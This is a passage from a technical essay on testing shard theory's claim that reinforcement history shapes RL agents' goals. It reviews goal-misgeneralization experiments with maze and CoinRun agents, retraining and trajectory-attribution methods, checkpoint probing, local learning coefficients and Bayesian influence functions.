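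For an agent of this size, storage can't have been the main obstacle. The game can regenerate each maze from its seed number, and the agent's actions over 200 million steps would take up only 0.2 gigabytes at one byte per step. Even storing every observation, a 64 × 64 colour image of about 12 kilobytes, would take about 2.5 terabytes. A checkpoint of 3.5 million parameters, at four bytes each, takes 14 megabytes, so a thousand would take 14 gigabytes. Most likely, nobody expected to need such records. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each, a thousand checkpoints would take 14 terabytes, and the cost of storage becomes a more serious explanation.

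Records would not have helped much without a way to analyse them. Researchers had methods for attributing a model's behaviour to a fixed training set, but the first such method for agents that gather their own data during training appeared only in 2025. Until then, the obvious option was to leave out some events and retrain, which takes a lot of computation when there are many candidate groups of events.

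The looser definitions of a shard probably contributed to this too. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, for example, takes its definition from the nine-thesis summary, and researchers who use that definition can identify a shard without examining its history. But no one has given this as their reason, and someone who only wanted to edit a network might have ignored the history under any definition.

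Team Shard announced the move to language models, but we can only guess how it affected interest in reinforcement history. In his AXRP interview with Filan, Pope said that most of a language model's cognition comes from learning to predict its data, with "a little bit of RL on top". If so, many influences in a language model have no reinforcement history worth tracing. But Pope said this in 2023, and developers have since trained models with much longer phases of reinforcement learning.

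### Was the history ever meant as a test?

Shard theorists could reply that their definition mentions reinforcement events to explain where values come from, not to provide a test for whether a circuit is a shard. They could compare it to the statement that rivers carve valleys, which doesn't require a geologist to trace each valley to particular floods.

Much of what Pope says in the interview fits this reading. He presents shard theory as an account of how values form, and the main lesson he draws from it is that a simple process can produce very complicated values. He wants AI systems to acquire values through a process as close as possible to the human one, because copying the process might also reproduce features of human values that nobody knew to specify. For that purpose, developers need to know which kinds of training produce which kinds of values, but not what effect each individual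 reward, such as a sip of juice, had.

In a note added to the transcript, Pope also argues that deep learning is not very sensitive to the order of events. He cites a study in which image classifiers with different designs and training data learned to recognise images in much the same order. If that is generally true, the broad character of the training data matters more than any single event, and detailed tracing would add little. But image classifiers, unlike reinforcement learners, don't affect their own training data. Pope's argument is also hard to reconcile with shard theory's thesis of path dependence.

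The reply shows that shard theorists don't need to trace every circuit before they call something a shard, but their causal story still needs testing. If rewards for cheese near the corner produced the agent's tendency to go there, an agent trained with cheese all over the maze should have a weaker tendency. Checking this requires training another agent, but not a log of the original run or an agreed measure of similarity.

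## Changing the reinforcement history and training again

Training another agent is the most direct test of whether certain reinforcement events produced an influence. The tester changes the events, trains a new agent from the same starting point and compares what the two agents do. This is practical for a small maze network, and researchers have also tried it on a language model with a planted behaviour.

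### Designing the comparison

Suppose a tester suspects that a maze agent heads for the top-right corner because it often found cheese there. The tester first needs mazes in which the candidate influences would lead to different actions, such as a fork with the cheese down one path and the corner down the other.

The tester then removes, adds or reorders events and keeps everything else the same, including the network's size and initial weights, the algorithm and the number of updates. If the agent gathers its own data, the easiest way to do this is to change the environment, for example by never generating a maze with cheese in the corner. The new agent then collects its own experience, so the comparison measures the recollection counterfactual. To measure the replay counterfactual, the tester would need a log of the original run, and the new agent would have to learn from actions the old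 one chose. PPO learns poorly from such data because it assumes a policy close to the current one generated it.

The tester should replace any events removed from the history. If the tester deletes 2,000 of 10,000 episodes, the new agent gets a fifth less training, and it may reach the corner less often because it is worse at mazes. Deleting episodes can also change the effect of those that remain. Many versions of PPO normalize the advantages in each batch to average zero, so removing the most successful episodes raises the advantages of the rest. The replacements should match the deleted episodes in number, length and stage of training, and if possible in the size of their advantages.

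Replacements have effects of their own, though. Moving the cheese from the top-right corner to the bottom-left removes rewards for going to one corner and adds rewards for going to the other. Trying several kinds of replacement helps show whether the result holds for all of them.

Measuring the effect of a changed history requires several retrained agents, because agents with identical histories can differ. Suppose agents trained with different random seeds take the path to the corner 70% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and a single agent with an altered history takes it 60% of the time. The standard error of a difference between two single agents is about 11 points, so the 10-point difference could easily be chance. With ten seeds for each history, the standard error falls to about 3.6 points, and a 10-point difference would be fairly convincing.

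Giving both agents the same seed doesn't solve this. Once the first altered batch changes the policy, the agents choose different actions and see different states, and from then on chance affects them separately.

### Moving the coin and the cheese

The best-known experiments of this kind predate shard theory. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied agents that stay competent in unfamiliar situations but pursue an unintended goal. Their CoinRun agent had always found the coin at the right-hand end of the level in training, and it still ran to that end when the coin was elsewhere.

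They then trained a series of agents, varying how often the coin was placed at random. Randomising its position in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the tendency to run past the coin, and more randomisation reduced that tendency further. Even the agent trained without any randomisation missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin seems to have had some influence on that agent, although its tendency to move right was stronger.

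The agent might have learned to run to the right, or it might have learned to head for the wall at the end of the level, since the coin always lay next to it. Langosco and colleagues tested which it had learned by making the wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, although its critic network gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. The same training had taught the policy and critic networks different things, so a tester can't infer the policy's influences from the critic's predictions.

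In the maze experiments, the researchers placed the cheese at random within a square region at the top right, and varied the region's side from 1 to 16 squares. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but location still affected their choices until the region was quite large. The team that later studied the 5 × 5 agent also examined others from this series and found that nearby cheese attracted all of them. Even the 15 × 15 agent sometimes went to the corner instead. Location seems to have mattered less in CoinRun, where *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could fetch coins from any part of it.

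These results show that reinforcement history affects how strongly an agent favours a location. They don't show which events caused this effect, because widening the region both reduces the number of rewards in the corner and adds rewards for turning away from it. To separate the two changes, a tester could replace some of the corner episodes with mazes that contain no cheese, and compare the resulting agents with agents that got cheese elsewhere in those episodes.

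Sometimes the reinforcement history doesn't determine which influence will form. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Every reward in training had been for reaching something both yellow and line-shaped, so the preference for colour must have come from something else, such as the network's design or its random starting weights.

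*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the result in a simpler 5 × 5 maze. It also found that changing only the random seed used in training could change an agent's preference. Someone who compared just one agent from each of two histories could therefore mistake an effect of the seed for an effect of the history.

A further experiment illustrates the problem with grouping events by the source of their reward. The agent got rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys, including those it had no use for. If we group events by reward source, the agent's key-collecting and chest-opening have the same history.

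### How many levels have to distinguish two goals

The 2% result in CoinRun suggests that a few events can matter a great deal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how few events are enough to matter. They call a level distinguishing if an agent pursuing a substitute goal, such as reaching the corner, can do noticeably worse on it than one pursuing the intended goal. They trained agents with shares of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, as well as 0% and 100%. Distinguishing levels replaced ordinary ones, so the amount of training stayed the same.

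A small share of distinguishing levels may not be enough. The return, the total discounted reward in a level, can be scaled to run from 0 to 1. If 1% of levels are distinguishing, an agent that always goes to the corner gets the best possible return in the other 99% and loses at most 1 point in each distinguishing level, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that only gets within 0.01 of the best return may settle on this agent, though it isn't guaranteed to.

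In practice the threshold depended on the task. With standard training, agents kept pursuing the substitute goal until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the intended goal, both in a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner and in a version of the keys-and-chests task. When the substitute was a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1% was enough to stop them pursuing it.

This is good evidence for a coarse version of the specificity claim. Swapping 1% of the levels for other ordinary levels should make little difference, while swapping them for levels with the cheese away from the dish changed what the agent pursued. The events that shape an influence most may therefore be rare, and a tester who looks only for the most common kind of episode could miss them. But distinguishing levels make going to the dish less rewarding and also make seeking the cheese more rewarding, and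 the average return doesn't show which of these effects changed the agent.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also changed how often agents revisited the rare levels. Their alternative training methods favour levels with high regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return in that level. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so these levels come up more often. When 1% of the corner-maze levels were distinguishing, all the regret-based methods produced agents that went for the cheese, while standard training did not.

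One regret-based method did worse than standard training in keys and chests because it estimated the best possible return from the returns agents had achieved. Agents rarely achieved a high return by luck in levels with few chests, so the method underestimated regret in those levels. A version that calculated the best return exactly and made new levels by editing old ones succeeded in all three tasks at every nonzero share the researchers tried.

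The level generator's settings therefore don't fully record an agent's training, which matters for testing the historical claim. Two agents can train on levels from the same generator and learn different goals because their algorithms repeat different levels.

### Training on one goal and then another

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports the most systematic experiment on training history so far. Brown and Young trained agents on one goal or on two in sequence to test whether the sequence predicts what an agent will pursue later.

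Their agents learned to reach an object in randomly generated 8 × 8 mazes. The object was black, red or blue, and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. Reaching it gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and each earlier step gave a reward of −0.1. Each stage of training used PPO for 3 million steps. Twelve agents each trained on one object. Copies of each agent then went through a second stage, one copy for each of eight red or black objects, which gave 96 more agents. The researchers later added pipelines (sequences of training stages) in which a second, unrewarded object was present, bringing the total to 298 agents.

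The test again put the candidate influences in conflict. Each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, with both objects placed in the maze. Some objects had colours or shapes that no agent had trained to reach. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. Scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted its more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

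Goals from the first stage persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, much more than an agent trained only on the red cross. To check that this was general, Brown and Young compared pipelines that had a feature only in the first stage with otherwise identical pipelines that had a different feature in its place. This matched replacement, which is needed to test the historical claim, keeps the amount of training the same and changes only the rewarded feature. Agents valued a feature far more if it had been part of their first goal.

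Shape usually had more effect than colour, whereas colour had more effect on Langosco's yellow-line agent. Crosses had the strongest effect of any feature, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. Two features rewarded equally often can therefore differ greatly in how strongly they influence an agent.

Earlier training also changed the effect of later rewards. A fresh agent that trained on a red cross came to value crosses highly. An agent that had first trained on a red diamond mostly came to value red more, and crosses much less than the fresh agent did. The training order mattered when the two goals shared a feature, but had no strong effect when they didn't.

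To predict such results, Brown and Young use a method called latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, and simulates how these change as the agent trains. The value of an object with features φ, and the probability that the agent goes for it when it is the only object, are

$$v(\phi) = \phi \cdot S w, \qquad P(\text{reach}) = \frac{e^{v(\phi)}}{1+e^{v(\phi)}}$$

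Here φ has a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the rest. The matrix S determines how quickly agents learn each feature and how much training on one feature affects the value of another. Training raises the goal's value until it reaches a ceiling, 1/τ. If training without a second object continues to that point, the new numbers are

$$w' = w + \frac{1/\tau - \phi_g \cdot S w}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi_g \rVert^2}\, S^{\top}\phi_g$$

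where φ with subscript g describes the goal. The numerator is the gap between the ceiling and the goal's current value. If the agent already values the goal highly, there is little left to learn.

With the fitted values, the ceiling is about 1.43. If we start from zero for simplicity, training on a red cross gives crosses a value of 0.97 and red a value of 0.47. If the agent trains on a red diamond first, red already has a value of 0.80 before the agent gets any reward for a cross, so the gap to the ceiling is smaller. Training on the red cross then raises crosses to only 0.36 and red to 1.07. If the red cross comes first instead, crosses end at 0.82, so the same two sets of rewards can leave a strong or weak preference for crosses depending on their order.

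Psychologists call this effect blocking, and Brown and Young note that their method closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning. So their results partly support Millidge's comparison of shard theory with behaviourism, at least for agents this simple.

To measure accuracy, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed choices, which is zero for perfect predictions. They also tried versions of the method with less information about training:

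| Prediction based on | Pipelines left out of the fit | Two-stage pipelines, after fitting only to one-stage ones |
|---|---|---|
| All stages, in order | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| All stages, ignoring order | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| The last stage only | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Nothing (all outcomes equally likely) | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Leaving out the first stage makes the predictions clearly worse, so the early rewards carry information that the later ones don't. The method also predicted which of two objects an agent preferred in 87.7% of cases, or 79.0% excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object. But these percentages are for the agents used to fit the model, and the version that ignores order scored almost as well (87.1% and 78.6%). The effects of order are real, but they explain little of the overall variation, and the method may not capture them properly.

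The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, so it can't represent an agent that likes red crosses but neither red objects nor crosses in general. It needs data from many trained agents before it can predict a new one. Most importantly, each pipeline used only one random seed. The averages across many pipelines are still informative, because each feature's effect shows up in many combinations, but a surprising preference in a single agent might be due to chance.

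The persistence result is strong evidence for shard theory's claim that particular rewards create lasting influences. The evidence for separation is weaker, because each reward for a red cross can strengthen both red-seeking and cross-seeking. Blocking also complicates the idea of "similar" events, because two agents can get the same rewards for red crosses and develop different influences. A tester therefore can't infer what an agent learned from the content of the events alone.

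### Removing a cluster of similar episodes

Brown and Young changed entire stages of training. In *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) instead removed groups of similar episodes and checked which decisions changed. This comes closer to testing Pope and Turner's definition.

The agents learned by offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on a fixed collection of recorded episodes and never gathers its own data. Removing an episode therefore can't affect the rest of the data, so retraining doesn't require a choice between reusing the recorded data and collecting new data.

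The method feeds each episode, or trajectory, through a neural network trained on sequences of states, actions and rewards, and averages the outputs into a single list of numbers. A clustering algorithm groups episodes with similar numbers. For each cluster, the method trains a new agent on all the other clusters, with the same algorithm, settings and initial weights. To explain a decision, it selects the cluster whose removal changes the chosen action most. If several tie, it selects the one whose removal changes the dataset least.

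They applied this to 60 episodes from a grid-world, 717 from the Atari game Seaquest and 1,000 from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They cut the longer episodes into pieces of 25 or 30 steps. The eight to ten clusters per task included recognisable behaviours such as falling into lava, refilling oxygen and taking long strides.

This procedure provides much of what is needed to test the similarity claim. The clustering defines "similar" before any retraining, and the retraining shows what each group of events contributed. The main weakness is that the removed episodes aren't replaced, so a large cluster might appear important only because the agent has less data without it. Replacing each cluster with the same number of episodes from elsewhere, and comparing its removal with the removal of a random group, would address this.

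As written, the method also selects a cluster even if no removal changes the action, because all the clusters then tie. That may be acceptable for producing explanations, but a test of the historical claim must allow for the possibility that no cluster mattered.

Attempts to reproduce the work had mixed results. *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues, 2024) found partial support for three of the original paper's claims and none for its study of human participants. Results from another Atari game, Q*Bert, contradicted one claim. Removing data did tend to lower agents' estimated returns, the confound that replacements are meant to eliminate. The attributions also varied widely between seeds, with one cluster's score averaging 0.500 ± 0.237 over five seeds. *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"* (Feng, Bot and colleagues,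 2024) was more positive about the method, but its participants found the explanations harder to interpret in complex environments.

Later work has tried to make the groups of events more precise. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) point out in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that a long trajectory may contain several behaviours, so they attribute decisions to shorter segments with one behaviour each. *TREX* (2026) extends trajectory attribution to agents with several objectives. Such agents would suit a test of separation because a tester could group their events by source of reward and get more than one group.

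### Would a stronger algorithm find the cheese anyway?

All the agents that gathered their own training data used PPO, so their dependence on history might be a limitation of that algorithm. A commenter raised this possibility about the maze-solving network, which had reached the cheese in about 69% of the test mazes under discussion. The commenter thought a better training process would produce an agent that simply finds cheese, and proposed trying DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on episodes simulated with that model.

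The commenter offered to bet at even odds that a medium-sized or larger Dreamer agent, trained with the cheese in the same 5 × 5 region, would reach it in more than 90% of test mazes, and gave a 20% chance that it would do so in more than 99%. One of the maze researchers would have been somewhat surprised by a success rate above 90% and very surprised by one above 99%. Nobody appears to have published the experiment.

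The researcher doubted that the original network was too weak for the task. The network reached the cheese in nearly every training maze, and so did a version with a quarter as many channels per layer. A colleague had also trained new networks of the same design and seen similar behaviour. These results are good evidence that the network had enough capacity, but they don't address the commenter's point about the learning algorithm.

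They also disagreed about small changes to the training mazes. The commenter expected that adding a second region at the bottom right would produce an agent that nearly always found the cheese. The researcher doubted that most slight changes would do this, but thought that scattering the cheese over 25 fixed squares throughout the maze might. The researcher also guessed that an agent trained with two regions would end up far to the right and either high or low when it missed the cheese. This prediction is useful because it links a particular training history to a kind of mistake.

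If Dreamer reached the cheese almost every time, this would show that the 5 × 5 region needn't produce a strong pull towards the corner, and would weaken any claim that path dependence is a general feature of reinforcement learning. Cheese-seeking could still be a product of past reinforcement, since all of the agent's rewards would have come from cheese. If Dreamer often went to the corner instead, PPO alone would no longer explain the habit. But a single Dreamer agent couldn't show that the location of past rewards was responsible, because something else might draw agents to that corner.

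The experiment would be more informative with several training regions. A tester could train Dreamer and PPO agents with the cheese at the top right, at the bottom left and anywhere in the maze, using several seeds for each, and check whether the agents' mistakes depend on the training region. Even if every Dreamer agent reached the cheese 95% of the time, its failures in the other 5% might reflect where it had found the cheese in training.

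Tracing the history of a Dreamer agent would be harder, though. Its policy learns from simulated episodes, so a reinforcement event can occur without the agent receiving any reward at that moment. Removing a real episode would change the model of the environment, and therefore many later simulated episodes.

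## Following an influence through training checkpoints

Developers save copies of a network's parameters, called checkpoints, during training. Unlike retraining, which shows how an agent with a different past would behave, checkpoints show how one agent changed during its own training. A tester who runs the same test on each checkpoint can find out roughly when an influence appeared, what the agent did before that, and whether the influence lasted until the end of training.

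Checkpoints alone don't show which reinforcement events created an influence. Suppose an agent ignores cheese at update 1,000 and heads for it at update 1,100. Something in those 100 updates completed the change, but they may contain hundreds of thousands of episodes. Earlier episodes may also have contributed, for example by giving the network a cheese detector that didn't yet affect its decisions. Checkpoints are better for ruling events out, since episodes after update 1,100 can't have created the influence, though they may have maintained it.

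### Saving checkpoints and testing them

Networks often change fastest early in training, so many developers save checkpoints at growing intervals, such as after 1, 2, 4 and 8 updates. By the end of training, this schedule leaves gaps of thousands of updates. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, ran into this problem with Pythia, a family of open language models. The public checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 10,000 were too far apart to show how an ability formed, so the researchers trained their own copy and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. Their copy was a different training run, because it saw the data in a different order and ran on different hardware. A new run can show how such models develop in general, but it can't fill gaps in the history of one particular agent, so it is safer to save checkpoints densely during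 the original run and delete the surplus later.

Testing every checkpoint may take too much compute. A tester can start with every tenth checkpoint, then test the ones in between wherever the result changes. This may miss an influence that appears and disappears between two tested checkpoints.

The test states should be the same at every checkpoint. If they come from the agent's episodes at that checkpoint, a change in the result may only mean that the agent now visits different places. The measure also shouldn't depend much on general skill. A rising rate of corner visits could reflect better navigation, so the difference between the log-probabilities of the two turns at a fork between the cheese and the corner is more informative than that rate.

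Researchers often test inside the network with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts something from the network's activations. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. For each square of the board, one kind of probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from where. Both did far better than probes given only the board, and the researchers could steer the agent by changing the relevant activations. They also fitted new probes to each of a series of checkpoints and found that the internal plans emerged at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computation before it moved.

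Refitting matters because the network may represent the same thing differently as training proceeds. Suppose one neuron signals cheese early in training and a different neuron takes over later. A probe fitted to the final network would read only the second neuron and miss the early signal. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found something similar when it followed grammatical features through the training of language models. Detectors for particular words or word pieces gave way to detectors for whole grammatical groups, even after the model's accuracy had levelled off.

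If everything is fitted afresh at each checkpoint, the results may not be comparable. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) explains that dictionaries of features fitted separately to each checkpoint are hard to match, since even two dictionaries that differ only in random seed contain partly different features. It instead uses a crosscoder, a single dictionary fitted to all the checkpoints at once, in which each feature keeps its identity but can point in a different direction at each checkpoint. In the Sokoban study, the probe's target also changes between checkpoints, because the correct answer depends on what the agent goes on to do. A more erratic agent is harder to predict from any activations, so the score at each checkpoint needs to be compared with that of a probe given only the board and trained for the same checkpoint.

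I would test each checkpoint with both the final probe and a probe refitted to that checkpoint. If the final probe already works at an early checkpoint, the influence probably had its final form by then. If only the refitted probe works, the network represented the information in a different form. Neither result shows that the agent used the information, so the tester should also change the activations at each checkpoint and see whether the agent's choice changes.

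### Regret, complexity and sudden change

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the workings of neural networks, describes developmental interpretability, which studies the training process itself. Researchers in this field ask whether behaviours appear in sudden transitions and what stages come before a given mechanism. The review gives the local learning coefficient (LLC), which describes how complex a trained solution is, as the classic example of a measure they use.

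The LLC depends on how precisely the parameters must be set for the solution to work. It is defined by the region of nearby parameter settings with regret at most ε higher than the solution's. Regret here is the shortfall from the best possible return, averaged over all levels. As ε shrinks, the region's volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the LLC.

For example, suppose a network has two weights, and moving them away from the solution by x and y adds x² + y² to the regret. The region is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the second weight has no effect, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. A low LLC means many nearby settings do about equally well, and researchers call such solutions simple. A solution can be simple in this sense even if its behaviour is hard to put into words.

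The LLC appears in a formula from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers models such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings can produce the same behaviour:

$$F_n \approx n\,G + \lambda \log n$$

Here n is the number of episodes the learner has seen, G is the solution's regret, and F is the free energy, where lower is better. The first term penalises poor performance and grows in proportion to n. The second penalises complexity and grows much more slowly.

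The formula describes an idealised learner that weights all parameter settings at once, each in proportion to e^(−n × regret). The total weight of the region around a solution is then about e^(−nG) times the volume of nearby settings whose regret is within about 1/n of the solution's. By the definition of the LLC, this volume is about n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm of the product gives the formula.

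Suppose a simple policy has a regret of 0.10 and an LLC of 30, and a complex one has a regret of 0.02 and an LLC of 130. Their free energies are then:

| Episodes seen | Simple policy | Complex policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 307 | 918 |
| 11,700 | 1,451 | 1,452 |
| 100,000 | 10,345 | 3,497 |

The learner gives more weight to the simple policy for about the first 11,700 episodes, and to the complex one after that. The switch is abrupt because the weights depend exponentially on the free energy. About 140 episodes after the switch, the complex policy has roughly 22,000 times the weight of the simple one. The theory therefore predicts long periods with little change, separated by jumps from simple, poor policies to complex, better ones.

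Real training updates a single network in small steps, and nobody has worked out how closely this matches the idealised process. The formula therefore gives us predictions to test.

### Cheese in the corner, stage by stage

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, January 2026, revised November) extended the formula from supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, to reinforcement learning and tested the formula's predictions. The agent is a mouse in a 13 × 13 grid with walls around the edge and none inside. The mouse and the cheese can be in any two different squares of the 121 inside the walls, which gives 121 × 120 = 14,520 states. With so few states, the researchers could calculate the regret exactly and inspect the whole policy at any checkpoint.

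The cheese appeared in a random square with an adjustable probability α, and otherwise in the top-left corner. The mouse got a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay. The researchers trained the network with REINFORCE, the plain policy-gradient method, using the discounted reward where many algorithms use the advantage.

At intermediate values of α, the agents went through recognisable phases:

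| Phase | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is |
| 2a | Takes a shortest path to the top-left corner and ignores the cheese |
| 2b | Does the same, but passes through the cheese if it lies on a shortest path |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese |

Not every agent went through every phase. Agents trained with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98 usually went from phase 1 to 2b and then to 3, while with γ = 0.99 they skipped 2b. At α = 1 there was no reason to favour the corner, and the intermediate phases didn't occur.

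The researchers placed an agent in a phase if its policy was within 0.15 of the maximum distance from that phase's description. Cutoffs from 0.12 to 0.16 changed the time between phases 1 and 2b by no more than 10%, but a cutoff of 0.085 lengthened it by 43%. Because dates for the start of an influence depend on such choices, a tester should fix them before looking at the results.

As the theory predicts, regret dropped steeply and the LLC rose steeply at the transitions. Elliott and colleagues call this pattern "opposing staircases". Across 25 agents with different random seeds, the estimated LLC averaged 28.4 in phase 1 (standard deviation 5.7), 126 in phase 2 (SD 47) and 329 in phase 3 (SD 85).

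Each of these estimates comes from a sampling procedure that starts at a checkpoint and disturbs the network's parameters at random, while also nudging them towards lower regret and back towards the checkpoint. The estimate is the average increase in regret across the disturbed networks, multiplied by a constant, here 1,000. An LLC of 28.4 therefore means that the disturbance raised regret by about 0.028 on average, compared with about 0.33 in phase 3.

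Part of the rise could have a more mundane explanation. Disturbing the parameters of a policy that already misses much of the reward can reduce its reward by less, so its LLC estimate may be lower for that reason alone. Elliott and colleagues showed that the LLC isn't simply a linear function of regret, and that the size of the weights changes in a different pattern. But this effect could still contribute to a nonlinear relationship.

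The timing of the transitions supports the theory less well than their direction. A fitted equation puts the move from phase 1 to 2b at about 990 updates for α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98. Each update used 9,600 rollouts, so the agent had seen about 9.5 million by then. With the measured LLCs, the free-energy formula gives that timing only if the regrets of the two phases differ by about 0.0002. The real difference must be far larger, because an agent in phase 1 wastes half its moves once it reaches the top or left wall, so the formula, taken literally, predicts a much earlier switch. The fitted equation also puts the transition later when α is higher, although the researchers reason that a higher α increases the incentive to leave phase 1.

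The equation is encouraging for the historical claim, though. It uses only α and γ, and it predicted the observed times to within about 9%. In this small world, the timing of an agent's development depends in a quite regular way on how developers set up its rewards.

An episode in which the agent didn't reach the cheese earned no reward, so under plain REINFORCE it contributed nothing to the update. That makes the reinforcement events easy to identify, but the level generator's settings again don't fully record the agent's training, because the agent's policy determines which levels produce these events. With α = 0.6, 40% of levels always have the cheese in the corner. An agent in phase 2b succeeds in all of these but in only about 29% of the random levels, those in which the cheese lies no lower and no further right than the mouse, so about 70% of its rewarded episodes come from the corner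 levels. In phase 3 it succeeds in every level, and the share falls to 40%.

In every run, the LLC gradually fell during phase 3 while the policy and the regret barely changed. The network seems to have moved towards a simpler way of producing the same behaviour, and the formula favours simpler solutions when regret is equal. A behavioural test would therefore suggest that an influence had settled while the computations behind it were still changing. If a shard consists of computations, as Pope and Turner define it, then it kept changing after the behaviour had stopped changing.

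Such measurements take a lot of computing time. Training one agent took about three hours on one graphics card. Estimating the LLC took about five card-hours per checkpoint, or 90 for the 18 checkpoints the researchers examined in a typical agent. Storing checkpoints takes little space, though. The network has only about 200,000 parameters, so saving it after each of its 8,138 updates would take less than 7 gigabytes.

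### What becomes of the corner habit

The phases describe the whole policy, so they don't establish that the agent's goal changed from the corner to the cheese. Training could produce the same sequence by replacing a corner-seeking computation with a cheese-seeking one, or by adding a cheese-seeking influence that grows until it outweighs the corner-seeking one.

Elliott and colleagues similarly contrast what they call the standard view, in which later policies refine earlier ones and add to them, with their own view that a transition can fundamentally change the underlying algorithm. Shard theory fits the standard view better, since in that view old influences persist beside new ones. But the LLC would rise in either case, because a corner rule with a cheese rule added is more complex than a corner rule alone, and so is a new rule that handles every position of the cheese.

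Phase 2b already contains two influences in the behavioural sense. The agent never moves right or down, even if the cheese lies that way, so the corner (or a habit of moving up and left) dominates. Yet when the agent is directly below the cheese, it goes up instead of left, so the cheese has begun to affect its choice between moves that both lead to the corner.

A few runs also passed through an extra phase, 2c, in which the agent took the best route to the cheese from only half of the grid. In one version of this phase, it had learned to go down for the cheese but still never went right. At least in behaviour, this looks more like the agent adding to what it had learned bit by bit than replacing it all at once.

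Phase 3 is harder to interpret, because a weak influence can persist without visibly affecting a perfect policy. Suppose the cheese is directly to the right of the mouse. Up, left and down are all wrong, but only up and left lead towards the corner. If the agent goes up 0.3% of the time and down 0.1%, it almost always gets the cheese, but the log-probability of going up is still about 1.1 higher than that of going down. A tester could average this difference over all such states and follow it through the checkpoints. A fall to zero after the transition would suggest that the corner influence had gone, and a stable value would suggest that it had only been outweighed. The tester should also compare agents trained with α = 1, which had no reason to favour that corner.

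Interfering with the network would also help. Mini and colleagues made their maze agent ignore the cheese by altering its activations. If a phase 3 agent headed for the top-left corner after a similar change, some of its corner-seeking must have survived.

Whether the corner influence persisted through training affects which events a tester should examine. If it did, its history goes back to the rewards of phase 1. If training removed it and later built something similar, those rewards may have contributed little to the influence in the finished agent.

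### When a training example matters

Checkpoints become more informative about causes if the tester can also estimate, at each one, what a given piece of training data would do to the agent. Lee and colleagues do this for supervised learning. They use the Bayesian influence function, which measures how a quantity of interest would change if one training example counted slightly more:

$$\mathrm{BIF}(i, f) = -\operatorname{Cov}\big(\ell_i(w),\, f(w)\big)$$

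Here ℓ is the network's loss (its error) on example i, f is the quantity of interest, and w is the set of parameters. The covariance is over many networks with parameters close to the checkpoint's. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) describes how to collect these networks using the same kind of random sampling that Elliott and colleagues use for the LLC.

Suppose three such networks have losses of 1, 2 and 3 on a picture of a dog, and 2, 3 and 4 on a picture of a cat. The two losses rise and fall together, with a covariance of 1, so the influence is −1. This means that giving the dog picture more weight would lower the loss on the cat picture. If the losses had moved in opposite directions, the influence would have been positive, and more weight on the dog picture would have raised the loss on the cat picture.

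Older influence functions assume the network has settled at a well-behaved minimum, and they require inverting a large matrix that often has no inverse for neural networks. The Bayesian version avoids the matrix and can be computed at any checkpoint. It needs no compute-intensive preparation, but each query takes more computation, so it suits studies with many checkpoints and a limited set of examples.

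Lee and colleagues predicted that influence would often peak when a network moves from one solution to another. Near such a transition, some of the sampled networks resemble the old solution and some the new one. If a share p resembles the new one, the mixture adds

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_j$$

to the covariance between the losses on examples i and j, where each Δ is the change in average loss from the old solution to the new one. This term is largest when p is one half. If the new solution is better on both examples, they appear to help each other. If it is better on one and worse on the other, they appear to conflict. A transition can therefore reverse the sign of an influence as well as enlarge it.

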